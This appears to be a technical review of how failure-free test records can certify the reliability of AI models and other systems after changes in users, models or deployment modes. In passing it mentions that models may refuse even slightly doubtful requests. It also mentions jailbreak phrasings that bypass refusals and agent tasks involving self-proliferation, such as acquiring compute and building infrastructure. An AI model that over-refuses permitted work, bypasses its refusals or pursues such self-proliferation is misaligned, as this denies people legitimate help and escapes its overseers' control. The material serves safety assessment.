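Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes how often each kind of demand occurs from how a particular group of users expresses it, including wording, format, language and attached documents. A change of users can alter either. The failure probability for a kind of demand is an average over the forms it takes, so it can differ between two groups who want the same thing from the same model. Sclar and colleagues, whom Zhao cites, found that changing only a prompt's format, while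 keeping its meaning, changed LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Zhao points out that this result shows how much form can matter, but not how often users encounter the bad formats.

Broad classes make the problem worse. Zhao also reports an evaluation in which GPT-4o correctly answered 90.9% of the questions in one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% in another. Suppose a developer treats reading comprehension as a single class and tests nine questions of the first kind for every one of the second. The error rate would be about 13%. If new users ask the two kinds in the opposite ratio, it would be about 41%, even though neither the model nor reading comprehension's share of all questions has changed.

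Finer classes reduce this risk, but they spread the tests more thinly. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated how many judged examples are needed to certify a system that must be right at least 90% of the time in every group of cases, and is in fact right 95% of the time. For an 80% chance of certifying a single group, it needs 179 examples. With fifty groups, it needs 450 for each, or 22,500 in all. If the system is right only 91% of the time, each of the fifty groups needs 13,407. These figures allow for some errors, so they don't apply directly to clean records, but there too, finer classes require more tests.

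Attackers are a harder case. A person who finds a phrasing that gets past a model's refusals will use it again and may publish it. These requests still belong to a class the developer tested, and that class may not make up a larger share of all requests, but more of the requests within it use that phrasing. Ten thousand clean tests with other phrasings offer little protection against it. Zhao restricts the reliability argument to ordinary service and leaves attacks to a separate security argument, which seems right.

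### When the way of running an agent changes

A new deployment mode can change the hazard without changing the difficulty of any step, because it changes how the steps combine. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example in which the same test record supports very different claims depending on what an agent keeps after a failure.

They consider a dangerous task with several milestones that an agent must pass in order, such as acquiring computing resources and then setting up its own infrastructure. Testers start the agent from a prepared state just before each milestone and see whether it passes. Because the task is dangerous, a clean record is one with no successes. Phuong and colleagues published such a record in 2024 for a task with four milestones. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unassisted runs at every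 milestone.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use forty failures of this kind to look for the longest *campaign* in which, with 97.5% confidence, the agent has at most a 1 in 100 chance of completing the whole task. A campaign is a series of attempts, each a single try at one milestone.

As before, the tester first rules out every set of success probabilities under which forty failures would have a less than 1 in 40 chance. Of the remaining sets, the most dangerous are, at least approximately, those in which all four milestones are equally hard. The chance of success at each is then 8.8%, since (1 − 0.088)^40 is about 1/40.

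If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row. A campaign of B attempts has B − 3 places where such a run could end, so the chance of completing the task is at most

(B − 3) × 0.0881⁴.

This stays below 1 in 100 up to 169 attempts. A computer-assisted proof that accounts for the attempts failed runs use up extends the limit to 185.

If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes anywhere in the campaign. The chance of that is about 0.8% in ten attempts and passes 1% at the eleventh, so the same forty failures certify only ten attempts. Agents that save their progress at only some milestones fall between the two cases.

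The gap widens as campaigns get longer. While the risk is small, a campaign with ten times as many attempts has about ten times the risk if failures reset the agent, and about 10,000 times the risk if they don't. To certify a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts, a tester would need about 1,200 failed runs in the first case and 16 million in the second.

If a developer gives an existing agent a memory that survives failures, the old record still supports a claim about the new mode. But that claim may be so much weaker that the developer has to repeat most of the testing.

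### The transport assumption

Even these numbers depend on two conditions that the tests don't check. The agent must pass the milestones in order, without shortcuts or other routes to the goal. Its chance of passing the next milestone must also be no higher than it was in the tests, whatever happened earlier in the campaign. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this second condition the transport assumption when it is applied to probabilities measured from prepared states, and they state that the audit does not test it.

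The guarantee can fail even if the agent's *average* chance of success stays the same. In the paper's counterexample, a task has two milestones, and the agent keeps its progress between attempts. A hidden factor, fixed at the start of each campaign, makes every attempt succeed in a share r of campaigns and every attempt fail in the rest. Testers who start a new campaign for each run will find that the agent passes each milestone with probability r. If they treat the milestones as independent, they will estimate the chance of passing both in two attempts as r², but the true chance is r. If r is 1 in 100, the estimate is 1 in 10,000, and the real risk is a hundred times higher.

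A hidden factor like this is easy to imagine for a language model. For instance, some users may have a prompt that switches off the model's refusals for a whole session. Such a factor would matter a lot in the case with four milestones. If the four successes are independent and each has a probability of 8.8%, the agent has about a 1 in 16,600 chance of passing all four without a failure. If one hidden factor determines all four, the chance could be 8.8%, or about 1 in 11. Nearly all the strength of the certificate comes from multiplying the four probabilities, which requires the transport assumption.

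There is also some evidence against the assumption. Højmark and colleagues reported in 2024 that estimates built from milestones can understate how often agents complete whole tasks. A prepared state may differ from the state an agent reaches on its own, and an agent with memory may learn from its failures during the campaign. New tools can also open a route that avoids a milestone altogether, and then the count of attempts no longer limits the risk.

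### What reweighting repaired in an experiment

Priye and colleagues tested how well certificates survive different kinds of change. They used *selective predictors*, systems that answer when they are confident enough and otherwise pass the case on, for example to a human. The two main measures of such a system are precision, the share of its answers that are right, and coverage, the share of requests it answers. The target precision was 90%.

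The experiments on change used CLINC, a collection of short requests to a digital assistant. Some requests are out of scope, meaning the assistant has no correct category for them. The researchers trained five models and repeated each experiment 30 times per model.

One experiment changed only the mix of requests, so that 30% were out of scope. The old settings gave a precision of 75.3%. Reweighting the old data with the exact new proportions raised precision to 93.5%, but coverage was only 45.5%, meaning that more than half of the requests were refused. With estimated proportions, coverage was higher, at 68.7%, but precision was 86.7%, below the target. Reweighting can therefore restore precision after a change of mix, but it may fall short if the new mix is only an estimate.

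In another experiment, the researchers kept the requests the same but turned some of the models' confident right answers into wrong ones. This resembles replacing the model while keeping the same users. Reweighting cannot correct for this change because every kind of request is as common as before, so only new labelled examples could help. When 5% of these answers were changed, new examples restored precision to 91.3% at 51.7% coverage. When 10% were changed, the procedure issued no certificate in any repetition.

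A developer could withdraw the certificate after detecting a change of this kind, but might not detect it quickly. Priye and colleagues tested a monitor that tracked two signals and obtained labels for 5% of the traffic. When 2.5% of the confident right answers had become wrong, the monitor detected the change within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. That is a large shift by the standards of reliability certification. If the claim is 1 in 1,000, a hazard 25 times too high would usually have gone undetected by this monitor for at least 2,000 probes.

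The experiments used fairly small classifiers and a precision target of 90%, so the exact figures won't carry over to frontier models and rare harms. The difference between the two kinds of change should still carry over, because it follows from how reweighting works.

### Assuming a model of how conditions switch

Another way to limit a change is to assume that conditions alternate between a few known states. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, studied the case of two, a calm one and a crisis. In Poudel's model, the chance of moving from one state to the other depends only on the current state. If the old data contain a share π of crisis conditions and the chance of a crisis in the next period is p, then

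future error rate − past error rate = (p − π) × (error rate in a crisis − error rate in calm).

The hazard is again a weighted average over demand classes, here with two classes whose shares change over time. Suppose a system fails once in 10,000 demands in calm conditions and once in 100 under a coordinated attack. If 1% of demands in the record occurred under attack and 10% do in the next period, the hazard rises from about 2 in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000.

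Poudel also proves that if the record contains no crisis, no amount of such data is enough to tell which of several possible crises will come, and some extra error is unavoidable at any sample size. This agrees with the result for untested classes.

Even when the record contains both states, someone has to predict how often each will occur next. Poudel tested this on 25 years of daily prices for ten stock market indices, using models that predicted whether an index would rise or fall the next day. When the formula used the actual share of crisis days, known only afterward, its penalty had a correlation of 0.729 with the real change in error. When Poudel estimated that share from past data alone, the correlation was 0.084, indistinguishable from zero. A classifier could tell calm days from crisis days almost perfectly, so the difficulty was in predicting how many crisis days would come.

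Stock markets have been through calm and turbulent periods many times, while a frontier AI developer may have changed its deployment mode only a few times and never in quite the same way. A bound that assumes a switching model is valid if the model and its probabilities are right, but the developer's short history provides little evidence for either.

### Which changes meet the conditions

A change of users can meet the conditions if the software stays exactly the same and the developer knows the new share of each kind of request or has limits on those shares. The new users must also phrase each kind of request in ways that the tests covered. Zhao proposes writing such limits into the claim. In Zhao's example, a company accepts a customer-support system only if the 95% upper bound on serious failures per billing dispute is below 2.5%, an illustrative threshold. The claim applies to one version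 of the service and one described group of customers, for a stated period and within stated limits on change. The company can then at least tell when the claim has expired.

The conditions are easiest to meet when the new users resemble the old ones, such as when a company extends a support tool to another region that speaks the same language. They are much less plausible when a developer opens a model to the whole public, because the public includes attackers and makes requests that nobody listed. Even then, the formula can show which classes contribute most to the bound and need more tests.

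Lifting a filter for approved researchers usually changes more than who the users are. If the filter blocked a class of request during the old period, the clean record for that class shows only that the filter worked, not how the model behaves without it. The developer has to treat the class as untested, but it can test the unfiltered model on those requests before granting anyone access.

A new model doesn't meet the conditions, because every qᵢ may have changed. Smaller updates can have the same effect, since Zhao counts a model's hidden instructions, sampling settings and filters, and the routing of requests between models, as parts of the tested configuration. The developer can keep the list of classes and their shares and use it to decide where to put the new tests.

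The order of changes therefore matters. A developer who opens the old model to new users before replacing it can use the class-by-class bound to extend the model's record to those users. If the developer makes both changes on the same day, that bound never applies.

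## The view that old evidence earns partial credit through a stated belief

A developer who replaces a model can't use the class-by-class bound, but usually has some reason to expect the replacement to be at least as safe. Some Bayesian statisticians would express that expectation as a probability and use it to decide how much the old record counts. This stated belief is the assumption that links the old system's hazard to the new one's. The resulting probability that the new system meets its target holds only for someone who accepts the belief.

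### One system

Bayesian inference multiplies the prior probability of each possible hazard by the probability of the observed record under that hazard, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The rescaled probabilities are the *posterior*.

A full prior contains far more detail than anyone has evidence for, and a clean record does little to correct that detail. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes an assessor who starts with every hazard equally likely and needs 4,602 clean demands to conclude, with 99% probability, that the next 46 will also be clean. A more careful assessor keeps only three numbers from that prior: the probabilities that the hazard is below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. Many priors share those numbers, and under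 the least favourable of them the same conclusion takes 46,861 clean demands. The first assessor needed fewer only because of the prior's exact shape, which no evidence supported.

In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor makes a few such statements, considers every prior that satisfies them, and reports the worst answer. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a simple version for self-driving cars. The assessor has confidence θ that the hazard is at most ε, an ambitious engineering goal, and wants to show that it is at most p, a less demanding target.

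To find the worst prior, imagine an opponent who may arrange the probabilities in any way that respects the assessor's statement. The opponent must put θ on hazards up to ε, and chooses ε itself, because a clean record does least to support the highest hazard in that range. The remaining 1 − θ goes just above p. The claim is false there, but only just, so a clean record is as likely as it can be under a false claim. After n clean demands, the confidence that the hazard is at most p is therefore at least

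θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

If θ = 0.8, ε = 1 in 10,000 and p = 1 in 1,000, confidence starts at 0.80 and rises to 0.827 after 200 clean demands and 0.908 after 1,000. It reaches 0.95 after 1,731. The frequentist calculation requires 2,995 for 95% confidence, though its 95% means something different. With θ = 0.5, the conservative method would need 3,270 clean demands to reach 0.95, more than the frequentist calculation requires.

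Zhao and colleagues' figures for cars show the same range. To support with 95% confidence the claim that a car kills no more often per mile than human drivers do, the frequentist method needs 275 million miles without a death. Someone who starts out 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than that needs 69 million, while someone who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million.

These statements can't support a claim stricter than ε, however long the record. θ also needs its own evidence. Zhao and colleagues would start from the share of similar systems, verified in similar ways, that turned out to be free of safety faults after long use. They expect the case to be strongest when a simple safety subsystem backs up the machine-learning part, because engineers can verify the subsystem, but not the learned part, by conventional means.

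### Two systems and the belief that links them

After a change, the old and new hazards are both unknown, and the assessor needs a statement that connects them. The *no-worse-than belief* is the assessor's probability φ that the new hazard is no higher than the old one. If φ is 1, every demand the old system handled without failure counts as if the new system had handled it. If φ is lower, those demands earn partial credit, and the assessor can calculate how much.

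Salako and colleagues, who objected to the identical-conditions rule as too strict, worked out the worst case for an assessor who has confidence θ that each system meets ε, and a no-worse-than belief φ. Keep θ = 0.8 and take φ = 0.9. The opponent then puts all the probability on four possibilities:

| Possibility | Old hazard | New hazard | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both good | ε | ε | φ + θ − 1 = 0.7 |
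| Only the new one good | 1 | ε | 1 − φ = 0.1 |
| Only the old one good | 0 | just above p | 1 − φ = 0.1 |
| Neither good | just above p | just above p | φ − θ = 0.1 |

These satisfy all three statements. Each system has probability 0.8 of meeting ε, and the new system's hazard exceeds the old one's only when the old system alone is good, which has probability 0.1.

Suppose that the old system has completed a clean demands, with a at least 1, and the new one b. The old system would have failed at once in the "only the new one good" case, so that case drops out. The confidence that the new hazard is at most p is then at least

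0.7(1 − ε)^(a+b) / [0.7(1 − ε)^(a+b) + 0.1(1 − p)^b + 0.1(1 − p)^(a+b)].

With 1,000 clean old demands and no new ones, this is 0.822. With 200 clean new demands as well, it is 0.847. Without the old record, the new system would need 363 clean demands to reach 0.847, so the 1,000 old demands replace 163 new ones. That number is the same for any value of b, because each clean new demand multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by the same factor, whatever the old record was.

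### The 2026 vehicle example

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply the method to a self-driving car that has driven safely in a city through the winter and will now drive there in summer. The car is unchanged. They use the same values of θ, φ, ε and p, and count traffic scenarios as demands. With 200 clean summer scenarios, they report a worst-case confidence of 0.844 without a winter record and about 0.899 with 1,000 clean winter scenarios. They conclude that 1,000 old scenarios replace about 120 new ones.

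The first of those figures can't be a worst case under the paper's stated constraints. With no winter record, only the summer hazard matters, and the calculation reduces to the one for a single system, which gives 0.827. The four possibilities in the table satisfy every stated constraint and produce exactly that value. With the 1,000 winter scenarios, they give 0.847 instead of 0.899. The paper leaves out the proof of its theorem and refers readers to earlier work, so it may rely on an unstated constraint. Under the stated constraints alone, its confidence figures are too high, although its exchange rate of 120 is lower than the 163 the formula gives.

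The paper's choice of φ is also loosely supported. It sets φ at 0.9 because difficult scenarios, such as rain in the dark, fall from 14% of winter driving to 9% of summer driving. That drop indicates how much safer summer should be if the difficult scenarios are the dangerous ones and nothing else changes. But φ has to express the probability that those two conditions hold, and the drop doesn't provide it.

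### How a longer clean record can lower confidence

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe the benefit of old evidence as levelling off, and it does no worse than that in the range they plotted, up to 1,000 old scenarios. With a longer record, however, the worst-case confidence falls. The next table uses the same inputs and no new demands. Its last column shows how many clean new demands the old record is worth. A minus sign means the new system needs extra clean demands to get back to 0.80.

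| Clean old demands | Worst-case confidence | Worth in clean new demands |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.778 | −148 |
| 1,000 | 0.822 | 163 |
| 2,200 | 0.835 | 261 |
| 10,000 | 0.720 | −489 |
| 100,000 | 0.0003 | about −10,500 |

Confidence drops slightly after one demand because a single success rules out the "only the new one good" case, which had been contributing 0.1. Confidence then recovers as the old record makes the "neither good" case less likely.

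Confidence later falls because of the "only the old one good" case. The old system is perfect in that case, so a clean old record of any length is certain and the case's weight stays at 0.1. In the "both good" case, the old system fails once in 10,000 demands, so each clean demand slightly reduces that case's weight, which drops from 0.7 to 0.258 after 10,000 demands. By then the weight of the "neither good" case is negligible, so confidence is 0.258 / 0.358, or 0.72. An extremely long clean record is strong evidence that the old system was nearly perfect, but nothing the assessor has stated rules out a worse successor to a nearly perfect system.

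With these inputs, no old record can replace more than about 261 new demands. A developer with a billion clean sessions would be worse off than one with 2,000.

Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to a prior in which an excellent old system implies an inadequate new one, since experience rarely supports it. They reply that nothing the assessor has stated rules it out. The assessor may have omitted a relevant belief or mistranslated the evidence, or the strange prior may be an extreme case of some reasonable ones. In Salako and Muhammad's account, the constraints are the assessor's beliefs, and the worst-case prior is a possibility they fail to rule out, not something the assessor believes.

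This could happen with language models. A model may have an excellent safety record because it refuses even slightly doubtful requests, which gives its developer a commercial reason to replace it with a less cautious one.

Zhao and colleagues ask of their own results whether an assessor could drop the old record when including it makes the result worse. In one of their examples, a car has driven 69 million clean miles and the assessor is 80% confident that its successor is no worse. The successor needs about 170 million clean miles, although 69 million were enough for the original. Zhao and colleagues answer that discarding knowledge may be unwise, and that the comparison isn't quite fair, because the assessor had a direct belief θ about the original's safety and has none about the successor's. Where an assessor has such a belief about both systems, it seems reasonable to report the result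 with and without the old record. Choosing between the two results after seeing them is harder to defend, and Salako and colleagues call picking the formulation with the most favourable result "unethical and dangerous".

### Different statements of "no worse"

A slightly different belief removes the fall. In *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) call it *unconditional improvement*. It is the belief that, whatever the old hazard was, there is a probability φ that the new one is no higher.

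The ordinary no-worse-than belief can come from statistics about two kinds of system. Suppose someone pairs systems built by older methods with systems built by newer methods, and the newer system is no worse in 90% of the pairs. That supports φ = 0.9 for a pair about which nothing else is known. But if the older system turns out to be exceptionally good, the newer one may well be worse, just as the child of an exceptionally tall parent is often shorter. Under unconditional improvement, the 90% would still apply even then.

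*Proofs of Conservative Confidence Bounds on PFD, Using Claims of Improved Reliability* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) shows that, under this belief, a failure-free record for the old system leaves φ unchanged. The assessor can then multiply φ by the confidence that the old system met the target. After the old system has handled 10,000 demands without a failure, that confidence is above 0.9999, so the confidence in the new system is at least 0.90, compared with 0.72 under the weaker belief.

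As the old record grows without limit, the worst case after b clean new demands approaches

φ(1 − ε)^b / [φ(1 − ε)^b + (1 − φ)(1 − p)^b].

This is the single-system formula with φ in place of θ. Old evidence can therefore raise confidence from θ to φ but no further, and the rest must come from new demands. Reaching 0.95 from 0.90 takes 830 clean new demands, about half of the 1,731 needed when starting from 0.80. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues point out that if a regulator required only 90%, the developer could in theory skip testing the new system altogether.

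Another wording looks similar but assumes far more. An assessor might be 90% confident both that the old system meets the target p *and* that the new one is no worse. With 1,000 clean old demands, this gives a worst case of 0.876 instead of 0.822. But if both parts are true, the new system meets the target too, so the assessor has assumed a 90% probability of the conclusion before seeing any data. An assessor who is 90% sure of "no worse" and 80% sure that the old system meets the target can claim only 70% for the pair, since the 10% and 20% doubts may not overlap.

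### What can justify the belief

Salako and colleagues go through several grounds for a no-worse-than belief, and the grounds determine which wording an assessor may use.

Adding an independent safety monitor to an unchanged system is one of the strongest cases. If the monitor can only prevent unsafe actions, the new system fails only on demands where the old one also failed, whatever the old system's hazard was. This supports unconditional improvement. The remaining doubt, 1 − φ, covers the rare cases in which added protection has made a system less safe. A filter that can only block a language model's replies comes close to this, provided that users don't change their behaviour in response and that blocking a reply never causes harm.

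Removing known faults also supports the unconditional wording, but less strongly, because repairs sometimes introduce new faults. The assessor can check how often repairs to comparable systems have made them less reliable.

When a system is completely replaced by one built with better methods, the evidence supports only the weaker wording. That evidence is about what the old and new methods usually produce, and any one replacement may be an unusually bad product of a good method. A newly trained AI model is more like a complete replacement than a repaired program.

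A move to an easier environment can also justify the belief. If the demand types on which the system is known to fail are less common in the new environment, and the failure probability within each type is unchanged, the overall failure probability must be lower. If the assessor knows only that such demands *tend* to cause failures in systems of this kind, the claim is weaker. The new hazard is then lower on average across the possibilities the assessor considers, but this doesn't establish how probable it is that this particular system's hazard has fallen.

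Many changes to AI systems make it harder to justify a belief that the system is no less safe than before. Opening a model to the public or giving it more autonomy usually makes its environment harder, so the belief would have to rest on improvements large enough to compensate. New models are also usually meant to be more capable, and Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues note that a change intended to improve performance is not in itself a reason to expect better safety.

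Zhao and colleagues argue against extrapolating a falling trend in minor failures to support the stated belief. Self-driving car companies, for example, publish how often a human driver has to take over, and the rate has dropped over the years. But some updates can make things worse even if the rate falls over many updates, and the prediction that matters is for the latest update, on which the trend contains no data. The trend also depends on the human drivers, who may intervene less as they come to trust the car.

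The remaining evidence is the history of comparable changes, which is what φ is ultimately about. Supporting a value like 0.95 would take something like the earlier run of 59 harmless changes, and there is no agreement on how often new AI models turn out worse than their predecessors.

### When the belief adds nothing

A weak no-worse-than belief has no effect on the result. With θ = 0.8, every φ between 0.2 and 0.8 gives 0.731 after 1,000 clean demands on the old system, which is lower than the 0.80 the assessor started with. The opponent can now put all 0.2 of the doubt about the new system on the case where only the old one is good, and old evidence can't reduce that doubt. The belief therefore helps only if the assessor's confidence that the change did no harm exceeds their confidence that either system meets its engineering goal.

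Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues think this will often be the case. They argue that safety channels rarely make a system worse, while machine-learning systems commonly fail more often than their designers wanted. That supports a high φ for an added safety channel, but not for a retrained model, because retraining changes the machine-learning part itself.

The requirement is stricter if the assessor has no direct belief about the new system's safety. With θ = 0.8 for the old system alone, the worst-case confidence is zero for any φ of 0.2 or less, however long either record is.

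The belief also weakens with every further change. Suppose a developer makes ten changes in a row and is 95% confident each time that the change did no harm. If the ten judgements are independent, the probability that all of them are right is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If they aren't independent, it could be as low as 50%, because the ten 5% chances of error could add up to 50%. The tenth version could still be no worse than the original if a later improvement made up for an earlier setback, but the ten stated beliefs don't establish how likely that is.

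In the example with θ = 0.8, the belief stops helping at the fifth change. 0.95^4 is 0.81, just above θ, but 0.95^5 is 0.77, and from then on the original system's record can only lower the worst-case confidence in the latest version. To be 95% sure over all ten changes, the developer would have to be about 99.5% sure of each one. A company that changes its models every few weeks or months may make ten changes in little more than a year.

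More recent records help because fewer changes separate them from the current version, but they are also shorter. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues leave to future work the general problem of a chain of changes in which only some are meant to improve safety.

### Doubt about the argument itself

The discussion so far has been about how confident an assessor can be that the hazard is below a target. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) argue that the risk of any new system comes mostly from the harm to expect if the hazard is not below that target.

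Every safety argument may be wrong. Engineers may have overlooked a hazard or relied on a false assumption, and the authors cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases in which approved assessments were badly wrong. Suppose that an argument claims a failure probability of at most q, the assessor is confident to degree c that the argument is right, and the failure probability is at most Q even if it is wrong. The probability of failure on the next demand is then at most

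cq + (1 − c)Q.

In their example, the claim is 1 in a billion, the assessor is 99% confident in it, and the worst case is 1 in 1,000. The bound comes to about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed figure. Nearly all of it comes from the doubt multiplied by the worst case, so with 10% doubt instead of 1%, the bound would be about 1 in 10,000. Halving the doubt would roughly halve the bound, while a stricter claim of 1 in a trillion would barely change it.

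The same reasoning applies to a no-worse-than belief. A φ of 0.95 leaves a 5% chance that the new system is worse, and it sets no limit on how much worse. If a worse system would fail once in 100 demands, that 5% chance alone contributes 1 in 2,000 to the expected failure rate, even if the old system was perfect.

A high worst-case confidence can also give a misleading picture of harm. The opponent in the confidence calculation puts the 0.2 probability that the system misses its target on failure rates just above that target, because a system that barely misses is the hardest to detect. Under that prior, with no data, the chance of failure on the next demand is only about 1 in 3,600. An opponent who wanted to maximize that chance would instead assume that a system that misses the target fails every time, which would raise it to about 1 in 5. Zhao and colleagues warn against reusing a worst-case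 prior for a different question because the resulting error is always optimistic.

Using the new system without failure quickly removes the most extreme possibilities. In the single-system example, 1,000 new demands without failure reduce the worst-case chance of failure on the next one from about 1 in 5 to about 1 in 5,400. Approaching an ambitious claim takes longer. Bishop and colleagues consider a claimed risk of 1 in 100,000, held with 20% doubt, and find that about 1,000 accident-free demands are needed to bring the risk down to 1 in 10,000, still ten times the claimed figure. They see this as a reason to introduce critical systems cautiously and in small numbers, which is the idea behind staged rollout.

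### The frequentist objection and the reply

A frequentist would object that the method doesn't control errors. In the single-system example, the assessor accepts the system after 1,731 clean demands. A system with a hazard just above 1 in 1,000 would pass that many about 18% of the time, more than three times as often as a 95% frequentist test would accept it. An old record can make this worse, because if a strong enough belief lets the developer skip new tests, a dangerous replacement passes every time. People also supply the inputs, and the developer with the most reason to believe in an improvement is the one who wants to release it.

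The Bayesian reply is that the 18% applies only to bad systems, while whoever decides on a release wants to know whether this particular system is bad. If at least 80% of the systems assessed meet the engineering goal, then at most 5% of those accepted after 1,731 clean demands miss the target. A frequentist test sets no limit on that share. Someone also has to decide about the new model on the day of release, when the frequentist bound from the old record is infinite. If that decision will depend on a belief about the change anyway, it is better to write the belief down so that others can dispute it.

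This reply is convincing about what the decision requires, but it doesn't explain where the numbers come from, and the 5% is only as reliable as the 80%. Assessors of reactor software can at least consult decades of similar projects, but assessors of a frontier model have much less to consult, and each generation differs from the last in ways that make the comparison doubtful.

The word "conservative" also applies only to the choice of prior. The calculation still assumes that demands are independent and that someone notices every failure. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that if the assessor isn't certain about independence, confidence first rises as the clean record grows, then falls, and eventually goes to zero. A very long clean run could mean that the system is safe, or that conditions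 have been favourable for a long time and failures will cluster when conditions change. They add that their results apply only between significant software updates or changes of environment, unless the assessor uses a model that links the periods before and after the change.

A developer may therefore make only a conditional claim that states every input. In the running example, the developer assumes that each version has an 80% chance of failing no more than once in 10,000 demands, and that there is a 90% chance that the new version is no worse than the old. Under those assumptions, after 1,000 clean demands on the old version and 200 on the new, the probability that the new version fails at most once in 1,000 demands is at least 85%. A regulator who accepts the other inputs but replaces the 90% with 80% gets 76%, which is less than the 83% that the 200 new demands support on their own.

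## The view that counting must restart under rules fixed in advance

A regulator who doubts that the new system is no worse than the old one can reject the developer's conclusion by changing one number, and the old record can't settle the dispute. The developer can avoid this dispute by leaving the old record out. On this view, every regime change creates a new system whose exposure count starts at zero, and only demands on that system count towards its bound. The impossibility proof is no obstacle, because the data come from the new system itself. But the developer has to write down what will count as evidence before the first session.

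### What to fix before the first session

In 2019 the US FDA proposed a scheme of this kind for diagnostic software. Makers could update their software without a new review each time, provided that the agency had already approved the kinds of change they planned and the protocol for testing them. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) works out what such a protocol might contain. A maker could propose any modification, including a harmful one, so the paper treats each modification as an entirely separate model. It also tests each one only on data collected after the test begins.

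For a language model, the rules might require evidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 sessions contain a harmful failure, under a written definition of harm. A session would count only after a reviewer had judged it. Any change to the model, its instructions, tools, filters or group of users would reset the count to zero. The developer would issue a certificate after 2,995 clean sessions, or withdraw the system at the first failure.

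Leaving any of these open gives the developer a way to improve the result afterward. A developer who reads an embarrassing session before defining harm can decide that it wasn't harmful. If the unit of exposure isn't fixed, the developer can count 300 clean sessions of ten messages each as 3,000 clean messages, which changes a bound of 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. And if nobody has defined what counts as a change, the developer can make a trivial edit after each failure, declare a new system and restart the count.

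### Choosing the start of the record afterward

Suppose a system's true hazard is exactly 1 in 1,000, so the claim is false. If the developer sets the start of the test in advance, the system has a 5% chance of getting through 2,995 sessions without a failure, which the 95% guarantee allows.

Now suppose an analyst has a log of 10,000 sessions with the same system, which will contain about ten failures. The analyst looks for a stretch of 2,995 clean sessions, calls everything before it a settling-in period, and reports the stretch as a clean record at 95% confidence. The log has a 37% chance of containing such a stretch, more than seven times the stated error rate. For a log of 100,000 sessions, the chance is above 99%. An analyst who restarts the count after every failure and publishes as soon as it reaches 2,995 will need 19,000 sessions on average, and is certain to succeed eventually.

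Choosing the start late does this damage only because the analyst also chooses the end. If the report has to cover the period up to a point fixed in advance, the last 2,995 sessions before that point are all clean 5% of the time, whatever happened earlier. A developer who decides when to publish usually controls both the start and the end.

*Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) states that ordinary confidence intervals are valid only at a sample size chosen before anyone sees the data, and that peeking at the data to choose the size is a well-known form of "p-hacking".

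### Inspecting the record continuously

That rule is less impractical than it sounds for a company that watches its service every day, because watching doesn't invalidate the bounds drawn from an unbroken clean record with a fixed start. The bound after n clean sessions is about 3/n, which falls below the true hazard q only when n exceeds 3/q. The system reaches that point without a failure 5% of the time, so the chance that any of the announced bounds is false is 5%.

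Extending a test after a failure raises its error rate. Suppose the developer plans 2,995 sessions, sees one failure, and extends the test to about 4,740, the length that would support the same claim if the plan had allowed one failure from the start. Each plan alone has an error rate of 5%, but a system with a hazard of 1 in 1,000 will pass one or the other 7.6% of the time. A further extension that allows two failures raises this to 9.4%.

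A *confidence sequence* removes the problem. It is a series of bounds U₁, U₂, U₃, … such that

P(Uₙ ≥ q for every n) ≥ 1 − α.

An ordinary bound meets this condition at only one sample size n. With a confidence sequence, the guarantee still holds if the developer stops for any reason or continues past a planned stop, but the interval is wider. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, found that one of their sequences stayed less than twice as wide as the usual fixed-sample interval while the sample grew a hundred-thousandfold.

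An *e-value*, which works like the winnings from a bet, can provide such a guarantee. The tester starts with one dollar and bets that the system is safe, at odds that would be fair if its hazard were exactly 1 in 1,000. If the hazard is that high or higher, the chance of ever turning one dollar into twenty is at most 1 in 20. A tester who reaches twenty dollars can therefore reject any hazard of 1 in 1,000 or more with 95% confidence.

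If the tester stakes everything on each session being clean, every clean session multiplies the money by 1/0.999, and a failure wipes it out. The money reaches twenty dollars after the familiar 2,995 clean sessions. A more cautious tester could bet as if the hazard were 1 in 10,000. A clean session then multiplies the money by 0.9999/0.999, and a failure divides it by ten. Certification without a failure now takes 3,327 sessions, about 11% more, but a failure adds another 2,557 sessions instead of ending the test. *Universal Inference* (2019) explains why the tester may stop at any time. If the system is unsafe, the money is not expected to grow, however the tester chooses when to stop.

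A developer who sets a maximum test length can get tighter bounds. *Confidence Horizons* (Mathis and Waudby-Smith, 2026) derives intervals that stay valid from one sample size up to a fixed multiple of it, and are narrower over that range than a confidence sequence with no end date. But the method works poorly for records with no failures. It relies on a large-sample approximation, and the interval's width is proportional to the standard deviation of the data. With no failures, the standard deviation is zero, so the interval would shrink to a single point at a hazard of zero.

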